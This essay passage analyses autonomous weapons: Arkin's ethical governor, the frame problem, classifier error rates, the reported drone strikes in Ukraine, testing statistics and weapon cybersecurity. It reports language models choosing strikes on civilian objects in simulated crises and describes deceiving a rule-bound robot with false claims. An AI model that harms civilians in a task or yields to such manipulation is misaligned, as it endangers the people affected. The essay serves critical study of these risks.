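The default also works only if the software detects a problem. R1 detected none, so it had no reason to hesitate. If the sensors label an ambulance as an army truck with 99% certainty, the governor will find no prohibition that applies. Users will also get frustrated if the governor often prevents the weapon from firing. Commanders may ask for a lower certainty threshold, or use the override in Arkin's larger design, which lets an operator overrule the governor and records who did so. Arkin also proposed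 a counter representing guilt, which would make the robot more cautious after each violation, but only once somebody had discovered the violation.

How good the software must be depends on how well people do, and they do not solve the frame problem perfectly either. Dennett notes that intelligent people often overlook obvious flaws in their plans, and get by partly because they check their progress as they go. Fleischman thinks an ethical governor is impossible, because complete formal rules for moral reasoning would need a "God's eye view" of everything relevant, and combat changes too fast for that. But no soldier has such a view either, so the argument shows only that a governor cannot be perfect, and Arkin never claimed that it could be.

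Lowering the standard does not remove the problem because, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out, a machine with limited time still needs some way to decide what to leave out. Its errors may also differ in kind from a soldier's. Dennett finds that programs that rely on stock situations behave sensibly while the world fits those situations but cannot recover when it does not, whereas people can usually fall back on a deeper understanding. A weapon might therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still occasionally do something that no soldier would.

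### Why legal rules are hard to code

Even if software had the facts, it would still have to apply the law to them. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) describes three difficulties with this. Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, takes Arkin's moral case seriously but thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow a law because they do it so easily themselves.

Rules vary in how specific they are. A computer command specifies exactly what to do and when, while a moral principle, such as treating people with respect, covers many situations without describing any of them. Most laws fall between the two, and they may forbid, require or permit an action. Arkin's prototype has prohibitions and obligations but no category for permissions. When an attack is permitted but not required, a soldier can use his judgement, whereas the prototype's governor blocks the attack.

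Laws also use words that are hard to define precisely. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces attacking at sea or from the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule could be very strict or demand little, depending on the standard "reasonable" sets. A programmer has to choose a meaning, and the treaty's wording does not settle which.

Finally, a rule can rarely be applied alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally understood this as a ban on assassination in wartime, a meaning readers could not guess from the words alone. Schieman also discusses vehicles that pick up the wounded without displaying a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on these vehicles, partly because fighters used them to recover weapons.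 Yet the emblem exists to protect the wounded, and the vehicles may be carrying them. A person deciding whether to fire has to weigh the purpose of the emblem against the reasons for the rules of engagement.

One objection is that a weapon does not need to understand any of this as long as its behaviour complies with the law. Schieman considers this objection important and has some sympathy with it. He replies that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would never learn that targeting civilians is always wrong. At best it would learn something close to that, and nobody could be sure what. He also doubts that it would handle cases unlike those in its training.

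The worry about learned rules is sound, but explicit rules offer less protection than he implies. A governor that absolutely prohibits attacks on civilians can still allow the weapon to kill a civilian whom the sensors have labelled a combatant. Whether the rules are written or learned, the only way to find out how often the weapon breaks the law is to test how it behaves.

### When people deceive the machine

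The governor could also fail because someone lies to it. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, the roboticist Gordon Briggs imagines a robot whose only moral rule is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The software applies the rule perfectly, but the operator wants the robot to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else.

The robot refuses a direct order. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it obeys, because nobody has told it that driving forward will topple the cans. The programmers fix this, so the operator says the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. After the next fix the robot relies on its sensors, so the operator says the owner has given him the tower. The programmers finally build a robot that rejects any claim from anyone who has given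 it a forbidden order. This robot is hard to fool, but an honest person who has mixed up two towers can't correct the mistake by explaining it.

Briggs concludes that such a robot has to work out what people believe and intend, and to tell a mistake from a trick. If it considered every possible trick, it would be as paralysed as R1D1. This is a thought experiment, and a real weapon could be built not to take spoken instructions. But an enemy can still deceive it without words, by hiding a missile launcher in a delivery van or making a school look like a barracks. Intentions also matter to the law, as with the civilian who steals weapons from a military base.

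Soldiers fall for tricks too, but they know a great deal about why people lie and can ask somebody else when a story sounds wrong. Arkin's prototype had no comparable knowledge of people.

### What language models change

In 2015, Klincewicz thought that networks working by statistical association might escape the frame problem, but that sophisticated examples were still only a promise. He did not consider machine learning as a solution. Large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, have since partly fulfilled that promise. They can answer questions about everyday consequences without frame axioms and without going through everything they have learned one fact at a time. For example, a good model asked about Dennett's wagon will mention the bomb.

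*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 13 such models directly on the frame problem. Each was given ten facts about a city, including that a building was about to collapse, trains were late, and mimosas were in flower. The models had to plan a visitor's walk to the library and say which facts mattered. They then had to revise the plan because a path had closed and the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60 over five attempts, and the other three commercial models averaged between 41 and 47. None of the small models, which can run on modest hardware, averaged more than 28, and one scored zero every time.

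This is weak evidence. The test used only one scenario, and a single language model, GPT-4o, marked every answer, including its own. The test also left out much of the difficulty, because the models were given ten short sentences describing the city and told that some could be ignored, whereas a weapon would have to produce the description itself. The scores do suggest that, at least in a written test, the larger models neither freeze like R1D1 nor overlook the obvious like R1.

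Tests of legal judgement have given mixed results. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose military actions over several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. They chose their actions from a written catalogue, so errors in identifying targets from sensor data cannot explain the breaches.

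*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer and older models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with legal problems such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. A model's score was the share of legal constraints its recommendations respected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a portable device, scored 31%. Stronger models have come out since, so the top score is probably out of date. But a score of 92% still means violating about one legal constraint in twelve, and some of the remaining mistakes were about proportionality.

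Both studies concern advice and planning by general-purpose models, most of them not adapted for military use. A military developer could probably get better results by training a model on the law of war. Neither study compared the models with officers given the same scenarios, so the studies do not show whether a machine would do better or worse than the people it might replace.

The gap between large and small models matters more for autonomous weapons than the top scores do. The largest models run in data centres, and a drone can use them only through a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the drone has to rely on a model small enough to run on board. Li and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when they compressed models to run on smaller computers, and also when they removed information from the scenarios, as happens in real combat. In Oka's test, one small model dropped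 from 28 points to 19 after milder compression.

Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and the newest models still have a version of it. Li and colleagues found that models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step before answering. A planner choosing tomorrow's targets can wait several minutes for the model to do this, but a gun defending against an incoming missile has to fire sooner than that.

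An engineer could also combine a language model with Arkin's governor. The model would describe the scene and list what might matter, including the chlorine in the truck, and the governor would apply its fixed prohibitions to that description. Klincewicz thought the most promising route was a hybrid of this general kind, in which networks sort information by relevance before a system of explicit rules draws the conclusions. The combination should overlook fewer things than the 2009 prototype. A model that accepts images could write the description from the drone's camera, which would deal with part of the representation problem. But the governor would have no independent way to check what the model wrote. If the model described a school bus as a troop carrier, the governor would not apply the rule protecting civilians, and the attack would go ahead.

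## Learned target recognition and what testing can show

A cheap drone that finds targets by camera can use an image classifier, a program that recognises a few kinds of object and is much smaller than a language model that could describe the scene. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, a classifier trained on a single kind of object can run on a consumer computer board, which is enough for a drone to pick its final target without a person.

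### How a classifier finds a target

Engineers begin with thousands of images in which people have marked and labelled objects, for example as a tank, a truck or a bus. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, produces a label for each object. When the label is wrong, the training program shifts the numbers slightly so that the right label would have scored higher. After many rounds, the network usually labels new images correctly if they resemble the training images.

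In flight, the software runs each camera frame through the network, which marks regions of the picture and gives each a score for every class it was trained to recognise, perhaps 0.91 for "truck" and 0.04 for "tank". If the developers have set a threshold of 0.8 and trucks are a target class, the drone steers towards the region that scored 0.91. With terminal guidance, the software only has to track a target the operator has chosen, whereas in an autonomous weapon, whether the drone attacks depends on the threshold.

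This avoids the endless search that paralysed two of Dennett's robots, because the network ignores everything outside its classes. It takes about as long to process an image of a crowded market as one of an empty field. But it also ignores the children standing next to the truck, unless someone has trained it to recognise children and programmed the software to respond to them. A score of 0.91 also doesn't mean that the object has a 91% chance of being a truck. Networks can give high scores to things unlike anything in their training images.

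### Why an accurate classifier can flag so many civilians

Suppose a drone searches a city with 100 military vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones. Its classifier detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones, so it flags 95 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones. If the drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, it will hit a civilian one about half the time.

The result depends on the threshold, the conditions and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the weapon might see. The invented figures below show how much each can matter.

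| Situation | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: 95% detected, 1% false alarms | 95 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 51% |
| Same city, stricter threshold: 70% detected, 0.1% false alarms | 70 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 12% |
| Same city in smoke: 80% detected, 3% false alarms | 80 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 79% |
| Military supply road: 95% detected, 1% false alarms | 8,550 of 9,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.1% |

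A stricter threshold spares most of the civilians but misses more of the enemy. The last row uses the same classifier as the first, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% detection and 1% false alarms for both places, even though the weapon would be far more dangerous to civilians in the city.

A soldier who misjudged 1% of civilian vehicles would also mistake a great many for military ones, but a soldier can look again from another angle or ask someone who knows the street. A drone can look again too, but a network that has mistaken a delivery van for an army truck is likely to repeat the mistake in the next frame.

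### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. Hindustan Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reported that one drone's software then selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone instead hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

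Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded that the software had picked the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contacting an operator, and none was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside drones of this type. The data were not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drones used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object to attack.

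The code is the most important part of this evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas might just be following a programmed route, as many missiles do. Software for recognising propane tanks suggests that this drone was doing more than following a route.

Some of the account remains inference. Ukrainian officials say they read the module from the drone that struck the city, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The reporters saw modules in two other drones that had failed to explode. The code also shows what a drone could recognise, but not what it was steering towards in its last seconds. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's version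 she said this would be true only if the findings were confirmed. Nearly all the press reports are based on one investigation, which relied heavily on officials of a country at war with Russia. The conclusion is probably right, but outsiders cannot check much of it.

It is also unclear how much the operators left to the software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes a drone directed at a particular petrol station, where the software picked the object to hit. That is close to terminal guidance. Hindustan Times describes operators who sent the drone to an area without designating a target, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon much better.

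According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear the building on its approach. The fatal error was therefore in its flight, and better target recognition would not have saved the three people. Testers who measured only how well the software recognised propane tanks would have missed that error.

Even a perfect flight would not have made the attack lawful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Propane tanks at a petrol station are civilian objects unless they contribute effectively to military action, and a classifier that recognises their shape cannot determine whether they do.

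### The reported test near Bakhmut

Autonomous drones may have killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test that probably took place in mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described the test to New Scientist at a press event. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, set to destroy whatever they found. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, they covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, which the developers called "Terminator" mode. The operators had no video and could not intervene.

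Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy's summary of the dead and destroyed: "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the number of soldiers killed at two.

This is weaker evidence than the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. There is no recording of the attack, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine's defence ministry to relax its rule against full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the technology works. On the other hand, he was admitting to something his government forbids.

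Even if everything he said is true, the test reveals little about safety. An inspection from the air can find bodies and a burnt truck, but it cannot show whether one of the soldiers was wounded or trying to surrender, or what else the drones nearly attacked. So the developers may have learned that their drones could kill, but not how often the drones would pick the wrong target.

Ukraine has since tested another system in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said it selected fuel stores and military equipment by itself. Meduza reported in August that there were no known deaths from those attacks.

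### What the Ukrainian figures measure

Most AI-guided strikes in Ukraine use terminal guidance. Figures on these strikes come largely from people with something to promote. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), it also claimed more than a million verified drone strikes of all kinds that year. But it gave no starting figure for the AI-guided strikes, so nobody can work out what share of the total used AI.

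The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming, and forecast a rate of about 80% with AI (Hunder, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*). A fivefold increase is therefore believable for a new pilot who starts at 10%, but impossible for a unit already at 30%, because its hit rate would exceed 100%.

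The scale of use is easier to establish for one weapon, the Hornet loitering munition. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites an unnamed defence source for the figure of more than 10,000 in three months. The Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this does not show how often it attacked without a person's approval.

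A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches its target, whether or not it was the right one, so a drone that flies into the wrong truck every time could have a hit rate of 100%. Assessing whether such weapons are safe for civilians would require the false-alarm rate and the base rate where armies use them, and none of these figures provides either.

### Changed conditions, camouflage and deception

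A classifier's error rates hold only for scenes like the ones its developers tested it on. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* notes that glare from snow hinders optical sensors, thick foliage hides a target's heat, and a sandstorm can make a weapon unreliable within an hour. Such changes can raise one kind of error more than the other. In the invented city above, smoke lowered detection by less than a fifth but tripled the false alarms.

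Even small differences between training and test images can make a classifier less accurate. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. The classifiers they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. Newer networks cope better with many such changes, but the new images were ordinary photographs, and nobody was trying to fool the software. A battlefield is likely to differ much more from the training images, particularly if those came from a simulator. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted in Rzeczpospolita, thinks developers trained the Zaporizhzhia software in virtual reality.

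Enemies also change the scene on purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. It is unclear how well this works. Such measures can hide a real target or give a false one the features that the software detects. Hiding a target mainly wastes the attacker's drone. False targets are a greater danger to civilians, because an army could use them to draw attacks towards places where people live.

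Deception makes testing harder than it is for most machines. An enemy can recover a drone, read its code and look for ways to fool it that the testers never tried. The Russian modules were unencrypted, which made this easy. Encryption would slow an enemy down but would not stop them from watching what the drones attack.

### How many trials are enough

A weapon that fails with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without failing. If that chance is 5% and a tested weapon completes all n trials without failing, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

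After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say that the weapon fails in at most 1% of cases. To show that it fails no more than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000. If the Hornet had failed once in 10,000 cases, that would still have meant roughly one failure in three months.

The Ukrainian ministry's test, on a very different scale, gave seven companies up to three attempts each. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Two hits were enough, and six companies passed. A drone that misses half the time would have an even chance of passing. Even three hits out of three would not rule out a failure rate as high as 63%. The ministry wanted to quickly find products worth buying, and the test may have served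 that purpose well. It was not designed to measure rare errors, and it apparently included no civilian vehicles that the drones could confuse with the target.

Defenders of the weapons can object that one failure in 10,000 is too strict a standard, because Heller's test requires only that a machine comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. If soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot at 5 cars in every 1,000, then 600 trials without an error would be enough to show that a machine does no worse. The objection is fair, but a better machine that wrongly shoots at 3 cars in 1,000 would have only about a one in six chance of completing those trials without an error. To prove that it is better than the soldiers, testers would probably have to run more than 3,000 trials and count the mistakes.

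All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A developer can easily run a classifier on 30,000 stored images, but if they are frames from twenty videos, they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Realistic trials would have to include smoke, damaged vehicles, frightened civilians and an opponent trying to deceive the classifier. Testers cannot put real civilians in front of a live weapon, so they use dummies, recordings or simulations, each of which leaves something out.

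War provides more trials than any test range. Ten thousand launches in three months could reveal quite rare errors if somebody recorded what each weapon hit. However, this evidence matters most for drones that fly without a radio link, which armies accept mainly because of jamming. These drones send back no video, and Small Wars Journal warns that they may leave few records of any kind.

### One fault in a thousand machines

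The failure rate of a single machine also doesn't show how likely many machines are to fail at once. In a fleet of 1,000 armed drones, each might have a one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong side on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one drone will fail per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million.

Now suppose that all 1,000 drones share a fault that some condition sets off on one day in 1,000. The average is still one failure per day, but no drone fails on 999 days, and on the remaining day all 1,000 attack the wrong side. This is called a common-mode failure. Testing one drone at a time will give the same failure rate in both cases.

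Drones of one model are closer to the second case, because they run copies of the same network. If an odd shadow makes one drone mistake a bus for a troop carrier, it will probably cause the same mistake in every other drone that sees the bus from that angle. Soldiers can also fail together, for instance when they all hear a false rumour or receive a bad order, but they differ in experience and temperament, so some will usually hesitate.

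An army can reduce the danger by using software from several developers. The US Air Force can already do this with the YFQ-44A, one of its new uncrewed jets, which has switched in flight between programs from two companies. This helps less if the companies trained their networks on the same images, since the networks may then make the same mistakes.

### Scharre and normal accidents

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) made this kind of failure central to the safety debate. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, asked how much damage a weapon could do before a person regained control of it. When a person has to choose every target, a faulty weapon will usually hit one wrong target before the operator can stop using it, but an autonomous weapon can go on choosing targets. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Scharre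 imagines one attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, while others of the same type do the same. The result could be "mass fratricide", with large numbers of weapons attacking their own side.

Defense One (2015) compared this danger with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. A switch to turn the weapons off might help, but only if the radio link still worked and the faulty software still responded to it.

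Scharre drew on normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that one problem leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

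Two sensible precautions interacted to cause an accident during a test of American drone boats, according to an account quoted in *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* on the blog Isegoria. Support vessels were towing the boats well out to sea before their autonomy software was switched on. To prevent collisions, the software also had a rule to keep 80 metres away from every other object. The software on one boat somehow came on during the tow, and the rule made the boat speed off while it was still attached to the support vessel.

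The theory explains accidents better than it predicts them. It gives no accident rate, so it cannot show that autonomous weapons would harm more people than soldiers do. Almost any accident also looks inevitable once investigators have reconstructed it. Still, the theory gives a reason to distrust a low failure rate measured by testing weapons one at a time, since the worst failures may appear only when many weapons operate together near an enemy with similar weapons.

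### The reply from well-run organisations

Other researchers noticed that some dangerous systems have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. Aircraft carriers, for example, launch and land jets on a crowded deck, often at night, with crews who are mostly young and soon move on. The researchers called such systems high-reliability organisations. Their crews train constantly, report small errors without fear of punishment, keep backups, and let even junior members halt an operation. On this view, accidents depend mainly on how an organisation is run, and an army that ran its autonomous weapons the same way could keep accidents rare.

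*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* adds the philosophical argument that a weapon can be called reliable or unreliable only for a certain task, in a certain place and with a certain user. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source works as designed even when it destroys a civilian transmitter. The fault lies with whoever fired it in an area with civilian transmitters, and the same missile could be acceptable against an isolated radar. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* likewise argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook how armed forces use them, as one part of a larger process with checks before and after.

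Developers test the software in stages, first in simulation, then on a range, then in a narrow military role with few civilians nearby, such as defending a ship. They allow wider use only when the results justify it. Each stage needs its own trials, but the early trials can be informative without being dangerous.

This is the best answer to Scharre for weapons with narrow tasks and careful users, but it is less convincing for a drone on its own. High-reliability organisations depend on people who notice that something is wrong and improvise, and a drone without a radio link has nobody to do that after launch. Good organisation is also hard to keep up in wartime. In 2003, trained US Army crews using the highly automated Patriot air-defence system still shot down two friendly aircraft, as CNAS (2017) recounts. And if reliability depends on the user, a weapon that one army operates safely may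 be dangerous when another uses it. The software that its users sent into the city of Zaporizhzhia was cheap and easy to copy.

*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a third explanation for military accidents, tracing them to flaws in acquisition and software development. One of its examples is the navigation software on the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. If this explanation is right, much of the risk arises years before a weapon reaches its crew, and even an excellent crew can only partly reduce it.

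### Recent test failures and changes to American testing

Recent trials have gone wrong in ordinary ways. In July 2025, two American drone boats collided off California during a naval test. One had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other hit its side, flew over the deck and landed in the water. Dawn, carrying a Reuters report, added that the captain of a support boat had been thrown into the water in another test a few weeks earlier. A year later, Ukraine invited manufacturers to show new interceptors for fast Russian drones. Two people familiar with the event told Reuters that many were hard to control at speeds sometimes above 400 km/h, and some crashed into fields and forests (Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*).

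These failures show that the prototypes still had basic faults in control and navigation, which are simpler problems than the difficult cases involving civilians. Tests are meant to find faults, so the failures do not show that the weapons will be unsafe in use. The main question is whether buyers will wait until developers have fixed the faults. Ukraine has strong reasons not to wait, since every month of delay means more deaths on its own side.

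The United States has less excuse, but it has also been cutting back. According to Small Wars Journal, the 2023 version of the American directive strengthened the requirements for testing and review. In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational testing office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed new weapons. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so the cut weakened an outside check just as the software was becoming harder to test.

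Software updates add to the difficulty. Small Wars Journal points out that procurement rules were written for hardware that stays much the same for years, whereas an update can change what a drone can do within a week. Strictly speaking, trials of the old version then don't count as tests of the new one. Developers can run the new version on recorded scenes overnight, which catches many mistakes, but they cannot repeat thousands of live trials after every update.

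Most military classifiers stop learning before they are deployed, so the version tested and the version used can be identical. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns about systems that would keep learning on the battlefield. Such a weapon might adapt to smoke or new camouflage faster than any developer could update it. But its error rates would change as it learned, and an enemy could try to make it learn the wrong things. To rely on test results, an army would have to switch off learning during missions and retest the weapon before each mission.

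## Computer security: complexity, hijacking and isolation

A weapon that passes every test can still kill the wrong people if an enemy takes control of it. Klincewicz bases his case on this danger. He argues that complex software leads to bugs (programming errors), bugs to vulnerabilities, and vulnerabilities to hijacking. Bugs that only cause accidents worry him less, because he expects developers to remove most of them eventually and thinks rare accidents might be acceptable.

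### From complex software to a hijacked weapon

Klincewicz cites research from 1990 that found a strong correlation between complexity and bugs. Few would dispute this, since programmers have more chances to make mistakes in a longer program. He also lists famous failures, such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in fatal accidents, and the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket. These cases show how much harm bugs can do, but none of them involved an attacker.

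Autonomy may also create new kinds of fault. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, suggests that an attacker might divert a machine from its task because a machine with limited time and computing power has to choose what to attend to. Atkinson offers no measurements to support this conjecture.

Extra complexity may matter less than Klincewicz supposes, because ordinary software already has plenty of bugs. Suppose programmers leave one bug in every 1,000 lines and attackers can exploit one bug in 20. A program of 87,000 lines would then have 87 bugs and a 99% chance of containing at least one they could exploit. A program a hundred times as long would give attackers more bugs to find, but they may need only one.

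Much of the complexity has also moved out of the code since 2015. Klincewicz expected a large collection of search algorithms, each written for a different kind of situation. In a neural network, most of the complexity is in the learned numbers, and the code that multiplies them can be fairly short. A bad set of numbers may make a weapon mistake a bus for a tank, but it does not let an outsider run commands on the weapon's computer. Flaws in the operating system and other software around the network can still allow that.

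Not every bug is a vulnerability, since many give an attacker no opening. Klincewicz's main example of a bug that often does is the buffer overflow, which occurs when a program receives more data than it has set aside memory for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls it may be able to make the computer carry out his instructions.

The step from a vulnerability to a hijacking is the weakest. A hijacker has to reach the flaw, perhaps through a radio link, a maintenance port or a supplier, and then get from there to the software that steers or fires. A small attack drone may fly for only ten minutes, so the hijacker would have to prepare before the flight, for instance by studying a drone that had crashed. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was unencrypted, which would have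 made such study easy.

The evidence supports the claim that complex weapons usually contain flaws and that a capable enemy will sometimes find one it can use. Klincewicz goes beyond the evidence in writing that outsiders will hijack autonomous weapons if armies ever deploy them.

### Intercepted video, lost drones and easy passwords

Two of Klincewicz's examples are well known. Militants in Iraq recorded video from the cameras of American Predators by picking up an unencrypted signal, but they could not steer the aircraft. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone and said its forces had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Klincewicz acknowledges that outsiders do not know what happened and that hacking is only one possibility.

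The best evidence for his pessimism comes from the Pentagon's own testers. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 on weapons under development. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

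Operators often failed to notice the testers' intrusions. One team worked for several weeks without being detected. When another team restarted a system to mimic an attack, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

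Some officials objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Testers and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy could spend months or years on a weapon, while one test team had only 41 hours. GAO did not name the weapons, and some flaws may have been gone by the time the weapons entered service.

These findings show that modern weapons in general are insecure, but not that autonomy makes them less secure. Many of the flaws were basic, such as default passwords and unencrypted communications, and had little to do with complexity. Discouragingly, programmes left even these in place, though they are much easier to fix than a subtle error in a million lines of code.

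Progress since then has been uneven. In 2021, GAO found that only one of the four services it reviewed, the Air Force, had service-wide guidance on how to put cybersecurity requirements into contracts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than the year before had done the recommended cybersecurity assessments before key decisions. Among programmes on a faster route for prototypes and early production, 4 of 19 had done these assessments in time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Several others planned to test later, when flaws are harder to fix.

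The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, lost about half its staff in 2025 and now has less capacity to check weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. DOT&E itself lists cyber among the gaps in what the department can test.

Ukraine has sent Russian Shahed attack drones off course by broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals, without altering the drones' software. A diverted drone still carries its warhead and may come down on somebody else. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot, which could then take control of others nearby.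 In armed robots, a flaw like that would let an enemy deliberately cause a common-mode failure.

In none of these cases did an enemy clearly take over an armed drone and turn it on its owner.

### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

Klincewicz writes that any computer system can be broken into. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came close to producing a counterexample with its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme used formal methods, in which engineers state mathematically what a program must do and a computer checks a proof that the code does it.

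The researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report that hackers working for the programme broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour. The researchers then rebuilt much of it in four steps.

1. They wrote a formal model of the software, which set out its parts and the data each could exchange with the others. Analysis programs checked it for security properties, such as that the aircraft carries out only unmodified commands from its ground station.
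2. They rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a programming language designed to prevent buffer overflows and similar memory errors.
3. On the computer that communicates with the ground, they ran the parts in separate compartments on top of seL4. This is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and a mathematical proof shows that it keeps the compartments apart.
4. They generated the final software directly from the model, so that the aircraft would run the design they had checked.

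According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers then spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The researchers then gave them access to the compartment that ran the camera, but the hackers could not get out of it or disrupt the rest of the aircraft. They failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board.

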